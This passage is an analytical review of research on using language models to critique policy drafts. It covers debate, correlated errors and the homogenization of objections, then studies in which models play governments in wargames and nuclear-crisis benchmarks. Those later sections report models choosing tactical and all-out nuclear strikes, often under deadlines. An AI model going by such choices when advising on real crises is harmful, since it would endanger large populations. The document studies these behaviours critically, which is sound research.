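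*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a severe case of debate reducing accuracy. On hard mathematics problems, a single Ministral instance was right 24.7 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 48.3 per cent when it revised its own work alone for three rounds, but was only 20.7 per cent when copies of the model debated, which used more than twice as many tokens.

Ferreira and colleagues found that teams mixing different models overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of one model. The mixed-family committees in Qian's study also voiced more disagreement when told to stress-test positions. But in Ferreira and colleagues' study, a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models beat the mixed team's debate by 1.0 point on average. A team's accuracy depended on how capable its members were rather than how many model families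 it contained. Mixing models still helped weaker teams, where a vote among several could be far more accurate than the best member alone.

Instances may also disagree usefully if they have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every instance reads the same text, their messages to each other cannot add information about the answer that the text lacks, although the extra writing may still help them use the text. The paper also shows that splitting the evidence does not guarantee success, because the instances have to share what they know and combine it correctly. In a test where each instance held only part of the evidence, debate did worse than random guessing among the four options.

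### Collecting objections instead of agreeing on an answer

Most of these experiments reward a group for settling on one right answer, but agreement can do harm when a drafter wants a wide range of objections. Suppose an important objection to the registry turns up in only 10 per cent of runs. The chance that it turns up at least once in nine independent runs is 61 per cent, but the chance that it turns up in a majority of them, and so would survive a vote, is about one in a thousand.

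The results therefore support using independent runs to find objections, but not taking the majority vote that usually follows. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with independent answers combined by one further model call. For the agreement, that call would merge duplicates and keep every distinct objection, including those raised only once. Many would be weak, so people would still have to sort the list.

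Evidence on whether debate would produce a better list is thin. Choi and colleagues tried it on news summaries and found little change over three rounds, but they scored word overlap with a reference text, which is weak evidence about criticism. Ferreira and colleagues note that diversity may have a different value in tasks where novelty matters than it did in theirs. Debate may be more useful after the list exists, for deciding whether one objection is right. One instance could defend the thirty-day notice period and another attack it, each citing the draft, while the drafters watch for a reply that settles the point. Most of the benefit in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments came from the first exchange, so one round is a sensible start.

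## Whether shared models narrow strategic thinking

Collecting objections from many independent runs helps only if the runs produce different objections. *Homogenization* is the loss of variety in ideas that occurs when many people use the same or similar models, and it can happen at three levels. One model may repeat the same objections when a drafter asks again. Models from different companies may give similar answers. People who use models may also write similar plans, even if the model improved each plan individually. A drafter can detect the first two by comparing lists of objections, but detecting the third requires comparing the plans of several institutions.

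### Five critics and one flaw

Suppose that the invented US–China agreement has a serious flaw and that any one critic finds it with probability 0.3. Five independent critics all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Five copies of one critic that always give the same answer miss it 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single critic. If the five give the same answer in half of cases and answer independently in the other half, they all miss the flaw about 43 per cent of the time, roughly as often as 2.3 independent critics would. Ten such critics would still miss it 36 per cent of the time, and adding more could not bring the figure below 35 per cent.

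Any two critics in that last case have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always find or miss the same flaws. But pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often a group fails. Suppose instead that half of all flaws can't be found by any model, and that each critic independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of the others. Each critic still finds 30 per cent of all flaws, and the correlation between two critics is slightly lower, at 0.43. Yet just over half of all flaws are now missed by all five critics.

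Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 per cent. Seventeen problems are few, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Still, the result suggests that comparing critics two at a time can underestimate how often a whole panel will be wrong together.

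### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, for people as well as models.

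Shared errors also make one model a poor check on another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than that one, because the key counted their shared mistakes as correct. A drafter who asks a second model to verify the first one's objections could run into the same problem.

The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where failing models chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the gap between the majority vote and that last figure is another reason to keep an objection that only one model raises.

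For numerical estimates there is a simple formula for how much shared error costs. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating rough quantities, so 30 estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones. This matters if drafters average several models' guesses about, say, how many chips a registry would miss. It matters less for objections, which drafters collect rather than average.

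Forecasting is closer to strategy than answering exam questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the formula above makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters comes from other research. Part of the 0.77 also comes from the measure, which subtracts each question's outcome from all three forecasts. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief about the world.

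### The Artificial Hivemind

Critiques are free text with no fixed set of answers, so researchers measure how similar they are. They use an embedding to turn each text into a long list of numbers, which they treat as a direction in space. The cosine similarity of two texts is near 1 when their directions are almost the same and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on 100 open-ended requests from real users. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced several identical phrases when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

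Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked how high such similarity scores would be if the ideas were different. A response that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief share a language, a topic and a format, all of which affect the score. In the original study's data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that the original study compared exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

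When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. This doesn't establish that models are more uniform than people, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither this study nor the one by Kim, Garg and colleagues collected a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that people had used language models to write most of the submissions. Kim, Garg and colleagues do cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more alike.

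Several causes are plausible. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to the large collections of web text that many developers train on. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) emphasises that next-token prediction rewards a model for learning common patterns. If these are the main causes, a new critic from another company will be less independent than it seems.

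### Reviews at a machine-learning conference

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) applied similarity measures to peer reviews. They analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detection tool had labelled 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They also had AI agents review 60 of the papers.

For a paper p with m reviews, the similarity within the paper is the average over all pairs of its reviews:

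IntraSim(p) = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two reviews. A second measure, InterSim, compares reviews of different papers. In the simulation, InterSim compares only reviews by the same model.

| Reviews compared | Human | Simulated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers (GPT-5.1) | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers (Claude) | 0.470 | 0.553 |

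The models often reused questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1 per cent. The gap within papers widened when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so shared boilerplate in the summaries does not explain it.

In the real reviews, the difference was much smaller. The average similarity across papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a gap of 0.29 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Some of the other reviews were partly written with AI, which could make the measured gap too small. The simulation also used a single prompt, while real reviewers presumably used many prompts and models. If so, the simulation exaggerates how alike reviews become in practice.

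Similarity between reviews of different papers is weak evidence of blind spots, since a reviewer who asks every author about sample size may be right every time. Similarity between reviews of the same paper is more relevant, but it can reflect shared wording as well as shared substance. The Nature-family study by Kim and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it matched the criticisms themselves, finding 21 per cent overlap between models and 3 per cent between humans.

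### Writers, executives and forecasters

In the best-known experiment on users, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to story ideas from a language model. Across 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories, readers rated the stories by these writers as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more alike. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that this could persist because each writer gains from using the model, while everyone bears the loss of variety.

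Later research has extended the finding to other kinds of writing and to decision making. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), writing tends to converge in style even when people use models from different companies. Style is easier to standardise than substance, though, and two treaties written in the same style could still set opposite rules on inspections.

Research on business strategy has tested the substance of models' advice, but not of strategists' own plans. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) examined seven tensions that companies face. The models mostly preferred differentiation to commoditization, augmenting workers to automating their jobs, and the long term to the short term, whatever the company's situation. Levina (2026) describes the choices as almost uniform across thousands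 of simulations. A model asked to design an AI treaty might similarly favour transparency and phased commitments, even where a signatory's interests made them unworkable. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that a model is not a colleague who "stress-tests assumptions", but they had asked the models for recommendations, and a model told to attack a plan may behave differently.

Spiro tested whether the models had influenced experienced human forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved towards what models later predicted. They also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first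 ones after the start of February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on a model for long.

None of these studies followed people who write AI governance plans, so the evidence on strategists is indirect. Models give executives similar advice, and one weak test found no clear sign that forecasters had adopted the models' errors.

### From similar objections to similar plans

The argument that shared models will homogenize strategy runs as follows:

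1. Models raise similar objections to a plan.
2. Planners use the same few models.
3. They revise their plans to meet those objections.
4. The revised plans become more alike.
5. Flaws that all the models miss then go unchecked.

The studies of peer review support the claim that objections cluster, but critics may raise the same objection because it is correct. Suppose that half of all candidate objections are sound, and that a critic raises a sound one with probability 0.3 and an unsound one with probability 0.1. An objection from one critic is then 75 per cent likely to be sound. If a second, independent critic raises it too, the probability rises to 90 per cent, but if the second critic is effectively a copy of the first, it stays at 75 per cent. The Colombian law results show that models can agree on mistakes as well as on real faults.

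Human experts may also converge, especially in a small field where people read the same reports and attend the same meetings. The reviewers in the Nature-family study rarely repeated one another, but journal editors often choose reviewers with different specialities. Three specialists in compute governance might repeat one another much more. In Spiro's study, human forecasters' errors already resembled the models' before ChatGPT launched. The two patterns of bias had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but models may have learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, a model critic would share the experts' existing blind spot without adding a new one.

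Planners may use the same few models, because only a few companies make the leading ones. But they do not all submit the same request. One institute may ask about verification and include classified inspection reports that another has never seen. Strategic thinking could still narrow among planners who use different companies' models if those models make similar mistakes.

Planners can also reject what a model tells them. GiveWell's researchers set aside most of the objections they received. Baumann and colleagues cite a trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27 per cent of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. Convergence depends on which objections people act on, and experts who reject most of a list may keep only the objections that fit their own views. Novices and people in a hurry are probably more likely to follow the list.

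Baumann and colleagues also had a model rewrite each of the 60 papers using the paper's AI review, without human oversight. The average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5 per cent, and AI reviewers scored the rewrites 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. The changes were mostly to style, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the review from the effect of letting a model do the writing. This is evidence that automated revision makes texts more alike, but only weak evidence that human planners would settle on the same policies.

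Convergence among plans, if it happens, is not always harmful. If ten institutes all learn that a training cap needs to cover post-training, their plans become more alike and better. The danger is a flaw that every institute misses. Suppose all ten plans contain the same flaw, and each institute uses one critic that finds it with probability 0.3. On average seven institutes miss it, whether their critics are independent or identical. But the chance that all ten miss it is about 3 per cent with independent critics and 70 per cent with identical ones. This difference matters in policy because an institute that finds the flaw can publish a warning for the others to use.

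Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated labour market. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable by any standard, just as several critics may reject the same clause for a good reason.

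The strongest reply to the argument is that models can help people who have no other critic. In both the Nature-family study and GiveWell's trial, models raised some good points that the experts had not. A drafter working alone could gain more. If the drafter adds the model's objections to their own list, no idea is lost. Variety falls only if the model's list displaces objections the drafter would otherwise have thought of, for example because reading it uses up the time set aside for review.

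### Which remedies have been tested

Using different models has a measurable but limited benefit. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that correlations averaged 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Chen found that a mixed group beat repeated samples from one model when the models were about equally good. Diversity also did not make up for weak members in the earlier debate experiments. For finding flaws, it is sensible to use two strong models from different companies, and to add a third if it is nearly as good.

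Rewording the prompt changes the mix of ideas more clearly than their number. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that told models to avoid what most language models would say. Among answers that a model could classify by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 under the best prompts. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompting could make individual ideas more novel while different models' ideas stayed close together. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, suggest combining remedies that address different causes, since two that address the same cause use more resources without adding variety.

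Another approach, which these experiments did not test, is to vary the source material. One run might receive the draft with a history of arms inspections, another with chip-smuggling cases, and a third with complaints from companies the rules would bind. People with different views of the problem should choose the documents, because having one model choose them all could bring back the same bias.

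Having people write their objections before they read the model's would protect ideas that the model might otherwise displace, and would leave a record of what the model added. The experiments described here did not test this order directly, but two conferences are running related trials, according to Baumann and colleagues. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns reviewers to work unassisted, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help, and senior reviewers judge the results without knowing which condition produced them. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after their time to reply to the human reviewers has ended, so the AI reviews cannot influence that exchange. A policy team could copy the second design with little effort by asking each member to submit three objections before anyone opens the model's list.

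## Models playing governments in military crises

A drafter who wants to know what a rival government would do about a plan needs a simulated adversary, not just a list of objections. Much of the research that puts models in charge of states places them in military crises. None of the crises described here involves an agreement on AI, but anyone who simulates a rival has to decide, as these researchers did, what the rival wants, which moves it may make, and how to determine who is winning. Those choices had a large effect on how the models behaved.

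### How a crisis simulation works

The designer first writes a profile of each state, covering its history, aims and forces, and sometimes its leader's temperament. The designer then decides which moves the model can make. Many designers offer a menu of actions that runs from peace talks to nuclear attack, and score each action's severity so that they can measure *escalation*, a rise in the intensity of a conflict. Others let the model propose any move.

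Each turn, a program sends every model a description of the situation and a record of earlier moves. The model writes reasoning that its opponents can't read, and may send messages or announce what it intends to do. Then it chooses an action. If moves are simultaneous, the program reveals them only after every model has chosen. Fixed rules or an umpire, which may be another model, determine the consequences, and the next turn starts from there.

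In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a two-player game of this kind. One model leads Alpha, which has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other leads Beta, which has a much larger army. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models choose from 30 actions, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scores 100 and a single tactical nuclear strike scores 450. The models see a description of each action but not its score.

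One example is turn 19 of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The scenario warned that defeat would destroy the regime, and the game was due to end after turn 20.

1. Each model assessed the crisis and its opponent's credibility. A turn earlier, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat (350) but made only a conventional assault (80). Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it said.
2. Each model forecast the other's next move. Gemini expected all-out conventional war (100).
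3. Each model announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. GPT-5.2 announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini could not see the announcement before making its own choice.
4. The program compared the two actions, shifted territory towards the side with the higher score, and reduced both sides' forces.
5. The program checked for accidents. With a probability of 5 to 15 per cent, it raises a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, to represent error or disobedience. This time it raised GPT-5.2's strikes by three steps, to 1,000.

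The game ended on that turn with Gemini's defeat.

### Eight nations in 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier game with more players and older models. Its eight nations were named after colours, and their profiles were simplified from those of real countries. Some were content with the world order and others wanted to change it. The same model played all eight nations in any one simulation. The five models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences.

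Each simulation covered 14 days. Each day, the model playing each nation wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chose from a menu of 27 actions. It could take up to three actions and send any number of messages. GPT-3.5 acted as umpire and summarised the consequences. Simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Escalation often came suddenly, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict it. They said that details of their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour, and warned against treating the results as a general account of how models make such decisions.

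### Twenty-one games of nuclear crisis

Payne used the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action that scored 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The count of 20 may be slightly too high, because the range above 450 also includes two threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to the top of the scale.

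Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. After 268 nuclear threats and strikes, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself.

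| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Mean severity, no deadline | Mean severity, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Claude's share of wins fell from 100 to 33 per cent under a deadline, though its own behaviour changed far less than GPT-5.2's. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear range in 17 per cent of its games, and its opponents learned they could advance against it safely. With a deadline, it reached that range in every game. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. In one of those losses, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

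A drafter who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the first kind of game would have thought it was a cautious rival. Payne suggests that training on human preferences makes the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance, but acknowledges that no one outside OpenAI can prove this.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne offers two explanations for the eight unused concessions. Training may make capitulation hard to learn, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A third possible explanation is that the rules give a model playing to win good reason to avoid concessions. Territory moves towards the side that takes the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity, so a state that makes a concession loses ground unless its opponent concedes even more. The rules also never reward a concession with a ceasefire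 or a settlement.

The scenarios also encouraged the use of force. One included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, the leader was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The scenario behind turn 19 included a mention of the taboo against nuclear weapons, followed by the statement that "all options must be considered".

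Each scenario either always had a deadline or never did, which makes the effect of deadlines hard to isolate. The two most alarming scenarios, about a first strike and the survival of the regime, both had deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to the greater danger. Payne notes the overlap, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the more likely cause. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

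Some of a model's apparent character may also come from the leaders' profiles. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it was erratic and described its own unpredictability as a tool. Gemini made some of these remarks while playing Beta, whose leader was described in his profile as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. However, every model played both states, and Payne reports that their styles persisted in either role.

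Both the rules and the choice of model affected how the games went. All three models played under the same rules, but in the scenario about wavering allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

### A border dispute that stayed peaceful

League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, the two analysts, from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had language models lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. They ran three versions a few times each.

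In the first game, the states tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The states avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

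League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. They contrast this with an explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that models were trained on a great deal of writing about deterrence and coercion and much less about how crises calm down. League and Dawson say their few runs can't decide between the two explanations. Unlike in Payne's game, their players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. They also don't name the models they used, so the models may have differed too.

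Payne's results give each side some support. The deadline gave a vague contest an explicit way to win, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive, as League and Dawson would expect. But in games without a deadline, Claude still escalated and GPT-5.2 did not, which suggests that the models themselves differ.

League and Dawson propose a direct test that would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary only whether players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. Repeating a single design more often would not help, because every run would share the same bias. They saw such a bias in their own Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that replays history this way would be a poor guide to how a rival would respond to an unprecedented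 treaty.

### Nuclear policy as multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions lack the back-and-forth of a game, but researchers can ask them thousands of times and change one detail at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country was making the decision. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order.

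In crises, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common. Together, the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis prompt only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency explains much of DeepSeek's apparent aggression, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear ones. But Gemini, the most consistent model, chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

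Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic strike had less effect, raising DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because some may reflect actual policy. In a sample of answers, for example, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

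The arms control scenarios are the closest to AI governance, since the model must judge whether a state should cooperate with an agreement that limits a dangerous technology. GLM refused to cooperate in 72 per cent of answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE cooperated in 59 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 56 per cent. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models.

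These figures depend heavily on the answer options, which were only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers added "None of the above" to three of the arms control prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The original options could not capture these conditions, which a negotiator would want to know.

An older benchmark, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), has the same difficulty. This project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a state that has declared a border treaty void can either accept the existing border or quickly send troops to occupy the area. The state can't ask for talks without doing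 one or the other.

Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark a year later, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any country. These results are compatible because the first benchmark covers all kinds of force and intervention, while the second covers only nuclear options. But a drafter who read only one could easily misjudge how models portray the United States.

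### Reasoning in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt alone can change a model's decision. The model advises Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a fictional resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so a launch wins at once with no risk of retaliation. Alpha's leaders expect to win, and the prompt contains no mention of civilians or ethics. Nine models received the prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times in each condition.

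When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was certain to win without a launch, the figures were 40 per cent and zero. When Alpha would otherwise lose, language made little difference, and Sonnet launched in 97 per cent of English runs and 90 per cent of Japanese ones. When a launch was unnecessary, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect of language, and most of those five launched nearly every time.

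Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Sonnet and the case where Alpha was already winning.

| Prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The reasoning language mattered much more. The top left figure also shows that the result is sensitive to other wording. Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of English runs when it had no instruction about language, and in 93 per cent when it was told to do all its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway.

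In Japanese, Sonnet often mentioned moral duty and the loss of millions of lives. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced both together.

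The study did not test Chinese, so it is not evidence that a simulated Chinese official should reason in Chinese. Even if the model answered differently in Chinese, the difference would not show which answers were closer to a real official's.

### Fifty words that halve escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation in the neutral version of the Rivera game. Elbaum, a computer scientist, and Panter are both at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They reran the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They chose it as a hard test because they expected its limited training and lack of training on human preferences to make it difficult to restrain. They ran each version ten times.

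| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature, which makes the output less random, reduced escalation. The most effective change was instructing the models to reason privately about de-escalation strategies instead of strategy in general. The game's prompt had about 1,800 words, and each prompt change added fewer than 50. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8 per cent.

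Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a user can make one small model less aggressive in one game. They did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims, so the less aggressive versions may simply have conceded more.

A drafter who simulates a rival wants to find out what the rival might do, so less escalation is not necessarily better. Prompting the model to show restraint removes some of the moves the drafter most needs to see. A low temperature has a similar drawback, because it makes the model repeat its most likely move and hides the unusual ones.

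### What holds across designs

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results across them can show the effect of the study design.

| Design | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Payne's game, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's game, deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent's final round, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |
| Multiple-choice crises | Under 2% of answers |

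The units differ, and a game with many turns offers more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question. Payne's figures may also include some threats. Still, the gap is so wide that saying how readily GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons is meaningless without describing the situation.

Rankings of models are also unstable. Claude escalated steadily in Payne's game but was among the most restrained models in the multiple-choice crises. These were different versions of Claude, which can behave very differently. In Touchent's results, with the two sides level and the prompt in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

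Three findings are more robust. First, models differ from one another when they face the same situation, so a result from one can't be generalized to all. Second, a model's choices vary between runs. Rivera and colleagues saw this in sudden escalations, and the nuclear benchmark measured it directly. Third, when the other side could strike back or the question didn't specify the consequences, models threatened nuclear attack far more readily than they deliberately chose all-out war. This last finding rests on only two studies, and the models Touchent tested launched freely when retaliation was impossible.

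### Simulating a signatory

Suppose the drafters of the invented US–China agreement want to know what a signatory would do if inspectors found unregistered chips on its territory. They write a profile of the government, give it to a model, and have the model choose among four actions: admit the violation, deny it, bar further inspections or withdraw from the agreement. The model chooses to withdraw in most runs. That result comes from one model, one profile and one set of options, and the drafters don't yet know which of these produced the withdrawals.

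The drafters can find out by varying three features that mattered in the crisis studies: whether the government has an explicit goal, such as overtaking the other country in AI, or sets its own; whether it chooses from the menu or describes its response freely; and whether it has to answer within a week or has no deadline. This gives eight versions, and running each 30 times gives 240 runs. Each feature divides the runs into two halves of 120, and a gap of about 13 percentage points or more between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. The drafters should repeat the test with a second model, and in the language the real officials would use.

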